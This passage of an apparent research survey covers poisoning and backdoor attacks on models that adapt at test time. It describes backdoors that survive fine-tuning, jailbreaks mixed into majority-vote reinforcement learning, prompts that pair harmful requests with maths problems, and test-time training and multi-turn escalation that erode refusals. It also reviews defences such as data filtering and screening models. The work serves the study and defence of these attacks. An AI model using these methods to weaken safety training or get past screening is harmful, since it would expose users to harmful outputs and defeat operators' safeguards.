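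To separate the effects of backdoor strength and alignment, Zhan and colleagues built versions of the 7-billion-parameter model that differed mainly in one or the other. Among versions with similar alignment, the weakest backdoors had a 23% success rate after fine-tuning and the strongest up to 95%. Among those with similar strength, better-aligned backdoors generally survived better, though not at every step. Because these versions shared a trigger, they support the role of alignment more convincingly than the comparison of two triggers by Cui and colleagues.

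Planting the backdoor made the model perform much worse, which would probably give the attack away. The 30-billion-parameter model solved 101 of 300 benchmark problems before the attacker altered it and 20 afterwards. Zhan and colleagues found that the refinement caused no further loss after the developer's training, but they were comparing against the already damaged model. A developer who tested the download against the original would have good reason to discard it.

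In both language-model studies, the attacker controls all training up to release and none afterwards. The attacker must also get the trigger into the model's input later, for example through a file that an agent reads. Test-time poisoning requires no such control over training.

### Removing poisoned data before the model learns from it

Lin and colleagues defend against a third kind of attacker, who can poison 5% of the training data in every task. Their learner uses a large vision model trained on ImageNet, whose weights never change. For each new task, the learner adds a small module called an *expert*, which uses the large model's features to classify images. The expert is frozen when the task ends, which would make any backdoor in it permanent, so they try to remove poisoned images before then.

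The defence first flags images whose label doesn't belong to the current task as suspicious. It then divides the images in each class into two groups by their features. Images with the same trigger should resemble one another, so it sets aside the more uniform group as suspicious and keeps the more varied one. In a class of 500 images with 25 poisoned ones, an ideal split would be 475 to 25. If the smaller group makes up more than 35% of the class, the split probably reflects natural variety, so the defence keeps both groups unless the class is unusually large, since false labels may have added images to it.

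This filter can discard many good images. A clean class that splits 80 to 20 loses its tighter group, even if that group is larger. *Selective recovery* is meant to limit this loss. The new expert first trains on the images that passed the filter. For each suspicious image, the most confident expert so far then replaces the original label with a pseudo-label. The defence accepts the image only if its gradient points in nearly the same direction as that of a typical image of the predicted class. It then trains the new expert on the kept and recovered images together. A poisoned image recovered with its correct label can help, because it teaches the expert to ignore the trigger.

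The gradient test is simpler than it sounds. For the classifier weights W_y that belong to the predicted class y, the gradient of the loss is

∂L/∂W_y = (p_y − 1) · h

where p_y is the predicted probability of that class and h is the feature vector that enters the classifier. The factor p_y − 1 changes only the gradient's length, so comparing the directions of two gradients amounts to comparing the directions of two feature vectors. Lin and colleagues refer to this cancellation themselves. An image that passes the test resembles the predicted class in the expert's features, but the gradient provides no independent evidence that the label is right.

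At test time, the model must also choose an expert for each image. The defence picks the expert with the class average closest to the image in the large model's features, rather than the most confident expert, because a trigger can make a backdoored expert very confident. Lin and colleagues tested the defence against the *BadNets* patch, a version of the latent attack by Guo and colleagues, and CBACL, which blends a faint pattern into the image. The ranges in the table cover all three attacks.

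| Benchmark | Accuracy, clean training data | Accuracy, poisoned training data | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 99.3% | 99.0–99.2% | 0.3–0.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 93.2% | 90.9–92.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 tasks | 93.5% | 91.2–92.1% | 0.2–1.2% |

Accuracy is at most 2.3 percentage points lower than with clean data. Each of these figures comes from a single run, but a smaller comparison on CIFAR-100 with the patch trigger used three runs. In that comparison, the defence reduced the same expandable model's attack success rate from 27.5% to 0.08%, and filtering the data did not lower accuracy, which was 89.9% without the defence and 91.2% with it. The experts add about 0.5 million parameters per task to a model of 86 million, and the learner doesn't have to store any old images.

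The evidence for selective recovery is less clear. In the three-run comparison, removing it barely changed accuracy (91.4%) or attack success (0.14%). In another test on the same benchmark, adding it raised accuracy from 61.8% to 90.7%. That test still chose experts by confidence, which may explain some of the discrepancy, but the paper doesn't reconcile the two results.

The comparison with other learners also favours the defence, because its experts trained for six passes over the data while the other learners trained for one. Some undefended learners already resisted the patch. On CIFAR-100 it succeeded only 2.5% of the time against one and 0.8% against another, although both were less accurate.

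The first check, on labels, may have done much of the filtering. In a diagnostic test on CIFAR-10, the attacker's target was always class 0, which belongs to the first task, so a poisoned image with that label would be suspicious in any later task, whatever its features. If the attacker chose a target within each task, the defence would have to rely on the grouping of features.

Lin and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the defence, and they acknowledge that such an attacker might manipulate the features to evade it. Their theoretical guarantee assumes that poisoned and clean images form clearly separate groups, which the attacker would try to prevent. The defence also can't help if the attacker controls a task's training, as in the original latent attack, because the attacker could leave out the filter. It also depends on the downloaded vision model, whose features determine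 which images look suspicious and which expert handles each input. A backdoor in that model would remain because the learner never changes that model's weights.

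## Language models that reward their own majority answer

Reinforcement learning usually needs some way to check a model's work, such as a known answer or a test that a program must pass. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a language model on unlabelled questions and treats the model's most common answer to each one as correct. This method, called *test-time reinforcement learning*, is a form of pseudo-labelling, so anyone who can add questions to the set can influence what the model learns.

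### One round of voting and training

For each question, the model writes 64 responses, with enough randomness that they differ. A program extracts the final answer from each response and finds the most common one, y. Response i, with final answer a_i, then earns the reward

R_i = 1 if a_i = y, otherwise 0

The model trains on 32 of the responses. The training algorithm compares each reward with the others for the same question:

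A_i = (R_i − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Responses with a positive A_i become more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely. If all the responses agree, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

Training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model this way on the problems of AIME 2024, a difficult competition, raised its accuracy on the same problems from 12.9% to 40.2%, although the training did not use the correct answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model without special mathematics training improved from 4.6% to 10.0%.

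These gains are surprising because the majority answer was often wrong. At the start, the mathematics model's majority answer was correct for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were right. Suppose 10 of 64 responses give the winning wrong answer, 4 give the correct answer and 50 give various other wrong answers. Those 50 correctly receive no reward, so 78% of the rewards are right. But this measure makes the method look better than it is, because the only responses rewarded are the 10 wrong ones.

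He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that the training mainly amplifies what the model already prefers. If the majority answer has probability p, the best possible result of one round is

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its previous behaviour. With β = 1, a probability of 0.40 rises to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 over three rounds. Real updates go only part of the way, but the direction is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, with a related reward for confidence. In only three cases did training change whether the model's preferred answer was correct.

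### Harmful requests among the mathematics problems

In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) mixed jailbreaks with the 83 competition mathematics problems in the AMC benchmark. *Jailbreaks* are prompts worded to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse, in this case a harmful one. The researchers added about 50 jailbreaks, or 60% of the number of problems, so jailbreaks made up 37.5% of the mixture.

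The five models had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. The jailbreaks came from three collections, one of which, the Llama artifacts, contains prompts tuned against the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Khattar and colleagues held back some jailbreaks from training and used another language model to judge whether the responses to them were harmful. The table shows the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful responses, before and after training on the mixture.

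| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 27% → 5% | 41% → 3% | 74% → 0% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 22% → 10% | 36% → 2% | 82% → 94% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 9% → 2% | 6% → 1% | 18% → 0% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 5% → 1% | 35% → 16% | 8% → 0% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 1% → 1% | 3% → 0% | 90% → 88% |

Harmful compliance fell in 13 of the 15 pairs of model and collection, stayed the same in one and rose by 12 percentage points in one. Khattar and colleagues call a fall *safety amplification* and a rise *harmfulness amplification*, because they think the training reinforces whatever the model already does most often. The results fit this explanation when the model mostly refused at first. In the three pairs where the model mostly complied at first, compliance rose in one, hardly changed in another and fell from 74% to zero in the third.

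Some of the falls in compliance are also weak evidence. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mathematics alone, its compliance with WildJailbreak prompts fell from 35% to 5%, a larger drop than when jailbreaks were mixed into the training data. Starting figures also vary between experiments, so changes of a few points mean little. The untrained 1-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 20% of WildJailbreak prompts in the mathematics-only test and 6% in the main one.

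The loss of mathematical ability, which Khattar and colleagues call the *reasoning tax*, is more consistent. In every pair, the model ended with lower accuracy than it reached by training on mathematics alone.

| Model | Before training | Mathematics only | With JailbreakV-28k | With WildJailbreak | With Llama artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 8.0% | 14.8% | 10.7% | 13.0% | 13.3% |
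| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 24.0% | 37.7% | 35.0% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 6.2% | 10.8% | 6.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 22.0% | 31.5% | 18.1% | 20.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 6.5% | 14.0% | 9.0% | 6.2% | 0.0% |

The Qwen models gained less than usual, while the Llama models ended up worse than before training in eight of nine cases. In the training logs, the models resorted to stock phrases. With WildJailbreak prompts in the mixture, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model often called a question a classic problem and answered 0. Its final accuracy was 1.2%, or one problem in 83, which is about what a model would score by giving the same number every time.

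Khattar and colleagues trained on the mixtures for 350 steps instead of 250 so the models would see a similar amount of mathematics. An exact match would have taken 400 steps, so the models saw about an eighth less mathematics. This shortfall could explain some of the smaller losses among the Qwen models, but not why accuracy fell below its starting level.

The experimental conditions favour an attacker. Few outsiders could supply more than a third of a model's training questions, and the method went over each question about 20 times, while an adapting model usually processes an ordinary user's input once. The models are small by current standards, and a single AMC problem changes the accuracy by more than a percentage point. The experiments do not show whether larger models, or other kinds of reasoning, would be affected as much. In further tests of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model,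 jailbreak compliance fell further as the share of JailbreakV-28k prompts increased, but the trend was not consistent across other models and prompt collections.

### Why refusals can win the vote

A response to a harmful request has no final answer to extract, so in these experiments the extraction program took the last token instead. Refusals tend to end in the same few ways, such as with an apology, whereas harmful responses end in many different ways.

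Suppose a model refuses in 24 of its 64 responses and complies in the other 40. If the refusals all end alike and no more than 5 of the compliant responses share an ending, refusal wins by 24 votes to 5. The 24 refusals earn a reward of 1 and the other responses earn 0. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, which gives

A = (1 − 0.375) / 0.48 ≈ 1.3 for a refusal

A = (0 − 0.375) / 0.48 ≈ −0.8 for a compliant response

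The model complied in 62.5% of its responses, but the training makes it more likely to refuse. As refusals become more common, they win later votes by a wider margin.

This explains how a model that usually complies can learn to refuse everything, as the smallest Qwen model did with the Llama artifacts. It doesn't explain why the next larger Qwen model changed in the opposite direction. The two models had similar initial compliance rates of 74% and 82%, or about 17 and 12 refusals in 64 responses. The individual votes might show the reason, but Khattar and colleagues did not report them.

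The effect also depends on how the code treats responses with no extractable answer, a choice that has nothing to do with safety. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method that counts only responses with an extractable answer and skips a question if there are none. With that rule, most jailbreaks would probably have little influence on training, for better or worse. Khattar and colleagues instead gave every response without a number the same blank label. In preliminary tests, this sometimes made models refuse even more, perhaps because refusals contain numbers less often than detailed harmful answers do.

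### Harmless instructions with a harmful effect

Khattar and colleagues then replaced the jailbreaks with 50 ordinary instructions from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. Compliance with JailbreakV-28k prompts rose in all five models, even though the added instructions were not harmful.

| Model | Compliance before | Compliance after | Mathematics accuracy, mathematics only | Mathematics accuracy, with instructions |
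|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 27% | 38% | 14.8% | 14.4% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 22% | 25% | 37.7% | 33.7% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 9% | 22% | 11.0% | 6.2% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 4% | 20% | 31.5% | 16.9% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 1% | 3% | 11.0% | 9.5% |

They suggest that the models learned to follow instructions more readily, including harmful ones, and cite earlier evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. But the reward depends only on how a response ends, not on whether it follows the instruction, so this explanation needs a more direct test.

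The instructions also lowered the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's mathematics accuracy by 14.6 points, more than any of the jailbreak collections did. The reasoning tax therefore probably does not come from harmful content or from the model becoming safer. A more likely cause is that the vote suits questions with one short answer and gives a poor training signal for anything else. An operator who trained on everything users typed could damage a model this way without any attacker.

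### Combining a harmful request with a problem

Plain jailbreaks usually made the model less harmful, so Khattar and colleagues designed prompts that combine a harmful request with a mathematics problem and tell the model to answer both. The response then ends in a number that many responses can agree on, whereas a full refusal ends differently and receives no reward.

With these prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's compliance with JailbreakV-28k jailbreaks rose from about 1% to 45%, while its mathematics accuracy fell to 3.3%. Compliance also rose considerably in both Qwen models. The result depended on which harmful requests went into the prompts. The large Llama model's jump came from prompts built from the Llama artifacts. When the prompts used JailbreakV-28k requests instead, its compliance rose only slightly, then returned to normal after step 100. The 1.5-billion-parameter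 Qwen model's compliance rose with the JailbreakV-28k requests but not with the Llama artifacts.

The reward may partly explain these mixed results. The vote counts only the final number, so a response that declines the harmful request and solves the problem earns the same reward as one that complies and solves it. The attack depends on the model treating the two parts as a single request. It also had an even greater advantage than the plain jailbreaks, because every training prompt was a combined one. Khattar and colleagues did not report results for a training set with only a small share of combined prompts.

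They also tested a simple filter that gives no reward when the majority answer is not a number. With plain jailbreaks and the smallest Qwen model, the filter prevented both the change in compliance and the loss of accuracy. It failed against the combined prompts in both Qwen models because those responses end in a number. Attackers can likewise craft inputs that pass the entropy filters used for image classifiers. An operator could instead screen each prompt for harmful content before training on it, perhaps with the same kind of model that judged the responses here. That might catch the combined prompts, but it would not stop the damage from harmless instructions.

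### When the majority deserves trust

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separated two reasons why a vote can be wrong. The sample may be unlucky, so that the winner is not the model's most likely answer, or the most likely answer may itself be wrong. Take a question with two possible answers, which the model answers correctly with probability ρ. The chance that m votes produce a winner other than the more likely answer is at most

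exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

With ρ = 0.6, this limit on the chance that the vote is wrong is 28% for 64 votes and 0.6% for 256, so more votes make the result more reliable. With ρ = 0.4, the same limits apply to the chance that the vote is right, so collecting more votes makes an error nearly certain.

One cannot tell from the votes which case applies. When a general Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, its responses grew almost unanimous. The majority answers were nearly all wrong throughout, and accuracy fell to zero. The model had solved only 0.8% of these problems before training, so it had almost no correct answers to reinforce. Wu, Tan and colleagues likewise observe in *Beyond Majority Voting* that correct solutions to complex problems are often in the minority.

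Such failures can happen without an attacker. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the original method collapsed in 3 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Their version makes more cautious updates when the vote is divided. It matched or beat the best of three earlier methods in 24 of the 30 combinations, including two ties in which every method collapsed. It addresses unlucky samples, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that wrong majorities generally can't be identified without outside information. It would offer limited protection against the refusals in the worked example. Because the refusals start with only 24 of 64 votes, the first updates would be cautious, but as refusals became more common, the method would treat the vote as more reliable.

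Shafayat and colleagues explain that long training tends to make models collapse because the reward measures agreement, which a model can most reliably achieve by giving the same answer to every question. After their model collapsed, it produced nearly random text followed by a stock answer, much like the Llama models in the jailbreak experiments. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that majority rewards helped only models with extra mathematical training. A general Qwen model improved at first on science questions, then converged on a single output and collapsed after 500 steps.

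He and colleagues are more optimistic about small sets of questions. In their experiments, training on 32 or 128 problems never led to collapse, while training on 512 or more always did. Training on 32 problems improved the model's results on other tests even when the majority answer was almost always wrong. They conclude that test-time training is a safe use of such rewards. But the AIME 2025 collapse happened with 30 problems, and the mixtures of jailbreaks and mathematics contained about 133 prompts. A small set may limit the damage when the model already has some skill and every question has a short answer, but an operator cannot assume that these conditions hold for prompts from strangers.

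A safeguard has to use information other than the model's own majority answers. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training when accuracy starts to fall on a small set of problems with known answers. That would have caught most of the reasoning losses here, but not every change in safety. When the smallest Qwen model trained with harmless instructions, its mathematics accuracy was only 0.4 points below normal, but its compliance with jailbreaks rose by 11 points. An operator would also have to test the model on harmful requests throughout training and be ready to restore an earlier version.

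## Language models that train on prompts and conversations

Some methods train a language model on text that one user has just supplied. They take a few gradient steps before the model answers or between two messages, whereas majority-vote training goes over the same set of questions many times. Two studies from 2026 attack such methods to make the model comply with a harmful request. In both, each user's updates go into a separate copy of the weights, so the attacker can't change anyone else's answers.

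### Training on the user's own words

A language model reads text as tokens and gives a probability for every possible next token. A user's message can therefore serve as training data without labels, because the model can predict each token from the earlier ones and compare the prediction with the actual token. *Perplexity* measures how well it does on a text of T tokens:

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p(x_t | earlier tokens))

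If the model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive tokens, its perplexity is 4, the same as for an even choice among four tokens each time. Test-time training on a message uses gradient descent to lower the model's perplexity on that message.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* that training a model to predict users' questions also improves its answers. They rely on the same kind of one-step approximation as the analysis of fading backdoors. A gradient step on a question makes its answer more likely if the gradients of the question's and the answer's log-probabilities have a positive dot product. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and questions from specialised fields, the product was zero or positive in 98.75% of 400 batches. Their method improved performance on specialised knowledge by at least 20%, whereas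 entropy minimisation, the standard approach for image classifiers, could make language models worse.

The approximation applies to harmful answers and refusals as well as useful answers, so it can't predict whether training on a harmful question makes the model more likely to comply.

Updating billions of weights for every message would be slow and could erase existing skills. Hu and colleagues instead train an *adapter*, a small set of added weights, while the main model stays fixed. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while two thin matrices of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096 have 65,536 in total. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA caused less forgetting than updating all the weights.

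The operator can discard the adapter after each answer or keep it for a whole conversation. By default, the method in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate adapter for each task, such as a visual puzzle with a few solved examples. An attacker then has to complete the attack in one short round of training. If the operator keeps the adapter, small changes can add up across messages.

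### When the weights reset after each answer

Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, tested three kinds of adaptation data, each modelled on an ordinary use of test-time training:

- *The request alone.* The model trains on the harmful request before answering it.
- *Supplied examples.* The attacker provides five other harmful requests, each with the first few words of a compliant reply.
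- *A reply opening.* The model trains on the first few words of a compliant reply to the request itself. This imitates methods that train on the model's own output, such as majority-vote training.

None of these data contain a complete harmful answer. The tests used 50 harmful requests and seven models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered every request ten times, and another language model judged whether the answers were harmful. The table shows the share of requests for which at least one of the ten answers was harmful. For each model and kind of data, it gives the highest share among four lengths of LoRA training, from one to ten gradient steps.

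| Model | No training | Request alone | Supplied examples | Reply opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 8% | 26% | 100% | 92% |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 10% | 8% | 96% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 2% | 38% | 100% | 96% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 2% | 22% | 98% | 88% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0% | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 2% | 2% | 78% | 96% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 4% | 8% | 94% | 92% |
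| Average | 4% | 17% | 95% | 93% |

Training on the request alone raised the average from 4% to 17%, but this figure overstates the effect. It uses the best number of steps for each model, which an attacker would have to find by trial and error. With the same number of steps for every model, the average would have been between 6% and 13%. The two largest models hardly changed, and a single request accounts for two percentage points. The effect also appears on other tests, such as 100 requests from a second benchmark, where the average rose from 5% to 23%, again with the best number of steps for each model.

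With supplied examples, the average was still 95% when every model used five steps. When Antonelli and colleagues put the same five examples into the conversation without training on them, the average was only 11%, and five of the seven models refused every request. The model sees the same examples in both cases, so the weight updates cause most of the harm.

The examples can also be about a different subject from the request. In tests on four models, the researchers trained the models on examples from one category, such as cybercrime, and then made requests from another, such as violence. For almost every pairing, the models gave harmful answers to more than 85% of requests. The examples probably teach the model to start complying, whatever the subject.

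Antonelli and colleagues conclude that the models become more compliant in general, since they also refuse fewer harmless requests. After five training steps on supplied examples, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model refused 1% of harmless requests, down from 13%. But the 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused 58%, up from 30%, so the training can also disrupt a model in less predictable ways.

No company offered a dedicated interface for test-time training, so the researchers repeated the attacks, unmodified, on Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service. After ten training steps on supplied examples, GPT-OSS, an open model with 120 billion parameters, gave at least one harmful answer to every request. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did so for 56% of requests after five steps but 2% after ten, perhaps because the longer training broke its answers. With the reply opening, both models gave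 at least one harmful answer to 98% or more of requests after ten steps. Training on the request alone never worked on Tinker.

The test shows that the attack works on a larger model and on someone else's servers. But customers of a fine-tuning service can already train a model on their own examples, so the test doesn't show that a chat service would accept such examples from its users.

### Broken answers that look harmful

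A few gradient steps on very short texts can break a model. It may repeat the opening it has just learned, restate the request or produce gibberish. These answers often begin like compliant ones, so the judge may label them harmful even though they contain no harmful information.

To measure this problem, Antonelli and colleagues added 50 broken answers from their own experiments to 300 answers that people had already labelled. The judge labelled all 50 as harmful, which raised its errors from 27 in 300 to 77 in 350 and lowered its accuracy from 91% to 78%.

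This 13-point fall in the judge's accuracy depends on how many broken answers they added. They describe it as the amount by which standard judges can overestimate attack success, but the error in an actual attack success rate could be smaller or larger, depending on how often the attack breaks the model.

The proposed solution is to have a language model first check whether each answer is a genuine attempt to respond. A version of this check that allowed for answers cut off at a length limit removed all 50 errors and raised accuracy to 92%. Simple rules against repetition and similar faults caught 45 of the 50. The attack success rates above already count broken answers as failures.

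### When an adapter lasts for a conversation

In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who can only send chat messages. The service answers each message and then trains the adapter on it, using Hu and colleagues' method. It never trains on its own replies, and it discards the adapter when the conversation ends.

The attacker sends 12 messages. The first 11 move in small steps from a harmless question towards a harmful goal, and the last one makes the harmful request. The service doesn't train on the last message before answering it, so any effect of the updates must come from the earlier messages.

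Gradual escalation can make a model comply even when its weights are fixed. Feng and colleagues therefore ran every attack twice with identical user messages, once with weight updates and once without, to isolate the effect of the updates. Another language model wrote all the messages in advance, so they could not depend on the replies. The tests covered 100 harmful goals and four models. A judge scored each final answer from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or higher counted as a success.

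The table shows how often a single answer succeeded when the model always chose the most likely token, and how often at least one of ten randomly sampled answers succeeded.

| Model | One answer, no updates | One answer, updates | Ten answers, no updates | Ten answers, updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
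| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |

Updates raised the success rate by an average of 13 percentage points for one answer and 22.25 points for ten. The ten-answer rate more than doubled for Llama and Gemma, the two models that resisted the attack best without updates. All four models are small (roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters), so the study doesn't show how larger ones would respond.

### What the updates contribute

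The rise could come from any training that disturbs the model, whatever the text. To test this, Feng and colleagues kept the attacker's messages in the conversation but trained the adapter instead on harmless questions about the same topic, harmful questions from another attack, or harmless instructions on other subjects.

Averaged over the four models, the ten-answer success rate was 44% without updates and 66% with updates on the attacker's messages. It was about 44% with updates on either kind of harmless text and 48% with updates on harmful questions about another topic. With these three comparison texts, individual models' rates differed by up to 11 points from their rates without updates, some higher and some lower. Most of the effect therefore requires training text that is both harmful and related to the final request.

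The updates also have an indirect effect because they change the model's replies during the conversation, which become part of the text it reads before the final request. Feng and colleagues separated the direct and indirect effects in Qwen3-8B by combining the conversation from one session with the weights from the other. They also made the final request with no conversation. This test used a more selective update rule, so one figure differs slightly from the main results.

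| Conversation before the request | One answer, original weights | One answer, adapted weights | Ten answers, original weights | Ten answers, adapted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the session without updates | 59% | 66% | 67% | 71% |
| From the session with updates | 60% | 73% | 80% | 85% |
| None | 1% | 8% | 5% | 35% |

For a single answer, swapping in the adapted weights raised success from 59% to 66%, while swapping in the conversation had almost no effect. For ten answers, the conversation alone raised success from 67% to 80%, while the adapted weights alone raised it to 71%. Much of this model's ten-answer increase therefore came through its own earlier replies, although these differed only because of the updates. The last row gives the clearest evidence of a direct effect, since the adapted weights raised the ten-answer rate from 5% to 35% without any conversation.

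Message order affects the updates less than it affects the conversation. Shuffling the first 11 messages lowered success in both kinds of session, but updates still raised the ten-answer rate by 16 to 26 points.

Another test involved sending the final request 12 times. Updates changed the ten-answer rate by at most two points in three of the models, though they raised it from 4% to 26% in Llama. The small changes are surprising because Feng and colleagues expect training to help most when the text is close to the final request. One possible reason is that the conversation contained mostly refusals, which made another refusal more likely.

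The effect was mostly limited to the request from the same session. When Qwen3-8B answered each request once, with no conversation, its answers were harmful for 8% of requests with weights adapted to the same session, 2.1% with weights adapted to other sessions, and 1% with the original weights. By contrast, the examples supplied in Antonelli and colleagues' experiments weakened refusals across many subjects. Those examples included the start of a compliant reply, whereas the adapter here learned only from questions.

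Updates also don't always give an attacker the best chance of success. Feng and colleagues tested an existing jailbreak that hides its harmful goal behind analogies until the last message. Without updates, its ten-answer success rate was 49% against Llama and 64% against Gemma. Updates made the escalating messages much more effective, but their success rate with updates was about the same against Llama (51%) and lower against Gemma (43%).

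### Screening messages before the model learns from them

An operator can check the text used for the updates or the resulting weights. To check the text, Feng and colleagues used Qwen3Guard, a language model that labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. They gave it each of the first 11 messages separately and ended the session at the first "unsafe" label. This stopped all 100 attacks before the final request, at message 6.56 on average. By then, the adapter would typically have learned from five or six messages.

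For the second approach, they used a detector designed by Antonelli and colleagues. The operator keeps a private set of 100 harmful requests with matching reply openings, and measures the perplexity of each opening before and after the update. If D_i is the fall in perplexity for pair i, the detector's score is

d = (mean of D_i) / (standard deviation of D_i)

A high score means harmful replies have become more likely across much of the set. In the original tests on four models, this detector caught every attack that used supplied examples and flagged at most 2% of harmless training requests.

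It flagged none of the 100 conversation attacks on Qwen3-8B, including 73 that succeeded. This is partly because a conversation attack mainly affects its own request, so it doesn't lower perplexity consistently across the 100 pairs, and the formula gives an inconsistent fall a low score. For example, if an update lowers the perplexity by 10 for five pairs and leaves the rest unchanged, the mean fall is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 2.2. The score is then only 0.23, far below the threshold of 0.77 for this model.

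Feng and colleagues also applied the detector to each update and used the highest score in each session. With the original threshold, it flagged 80% of the attacks but also 81% of 400 ordinary conversations. It again caught none of the attacks when they chose a threshold that flagged at most 2% of ordinary conversations.

Screening is the better safeguard in this comparison, but Feng and colleagues don't report how often it would block ordinary conversations. Other results suggest that this rate depends on what users write. *PGuard* (2026) reports that the same version of Qwen3Guard flagged 13% of harmless messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, but only 0.4% of the instructions in a standard training set. Those figures include text labeled "controversial", so the rates for "unsafe" alone would be lower. In *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), where only "unsafe" labels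 counted, a smaller version flagged 0.13% of general instructions and none of the problems in a mathematics dataset.

Even a low false alarm rate can add up over a conversation. If each harmless message independently had a 1% chance of setting off an alarm, about 10% of conversations with 11 harmless messages would contain at least one false alarm. At 13%, the share would be 78%. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make both shares smaller.

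The operator also has to decide whether to count "controversial" messages as unsafe, and neither choice is best for every service. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the 8-billion-parameter version classified prompts better on some benchmarks when these messages counted as unsafe, and on others when they counted as safe.

A false alarm would do less harm if the service answered the message as usual and only skipped the update. But the attacker could still escalate the conversation, so the attack could succeed as often as it does against fixed weights. It might succeed more often, because the adapter would keep what it had learned from messages that passed the screen. Feng and colleagues ended the session at the first alarm, so their result doesn't show how well this milder policy would work.

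The attackers in this test also made no attempt to avoid the screen. Their messages became openly harmful, were based on goals from a public benchmark, and stayed the same whatever the service did. Screening models can do much worse on unfamiliar wording. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91% on public prompts to 34% on 145 new ones.

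However, an attacker who avoids harmful wording may lose most of the benefit of the updates. In the replacement test, harmless questions on the same topic hardly made the attack more successful. Updates also gave no consistent advantage to the attack that used analogies, or to another that approached its goal through seemingly innocent questions. But nobody had designed those messages to influence an adapter. A harder test would let the attacker rewrite each message until it passed the screen, and use a surrogate model to check that training on the message still made the final request more likely to succeed.

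## What the attacks share and which future models would be exposed

The attacks differ mainly in which part of the model changes, how long the change lasts and who uses the changed model.

| Attack | What changes | How long it lasts | Who is affected | Learning signal | What the attacker needs | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious images in a shared batch | Batch statistics, scales and shifts | One batch | Other people in the batch | Entropy or pseudo-labels | Current weights, usually the other images, 2.5–20% of the batch | Image classifier, tens of millions of weights |
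| Poisoning an image model by queries | Statistics, scales and shifts, sometimes whole layers | Until benign inputs or a reset undo it | All later users | Entropy, pseudo-labels or rotation | Adaptation method or released weights, and a few images to half the stream | Same |
| Trigger in test-time images | Mostly batch statistics | One batch; longer is untested | People whose images carry the trigger | Entropy or pseudo-labels | Released weights, 10–50% of the batch, trigger in victims' images | Same |
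| Forced forgetting | Model weights | Until retraining or rollback | Users of an old task | Supplied labels | Part or all of one task's data, sometimes the weights | Small image classifier |
| Backdoor that survives training | Model weights | Through later clean training | Anyone whose input contains the trigger | Labels, example text or rewards | Control of earlier training or its code, and a later input | 30 billion parameters |
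| Poisoned majority vote | Model weights | Until rollback | Everyone who uses the trained model | Agreement among the model's answers | Over a third of the training prompts | 8 billion |
| Training before one answer | Adapter or all weights | One answer | Only the attacker's copy | Next-token prediction | The request, examples or a reply opening | 70 billion; 120 billion on a fine-tuning service |
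| Training during a conversation | Adapter | One conversation | Only the attacker's copy | Next-token prediction | Eleven messages before the request | 8 billion |

In every row, the attacker's input largely determines the signal that drives the update. Filters that reuse this signal are therefore easy to pass, as happened with the entropy filters for images and the numbers-only filter for majority votes. The safeguards that worked better usually relied on something the attacker had not supplied, such as clean stored examples or a separate screening model.

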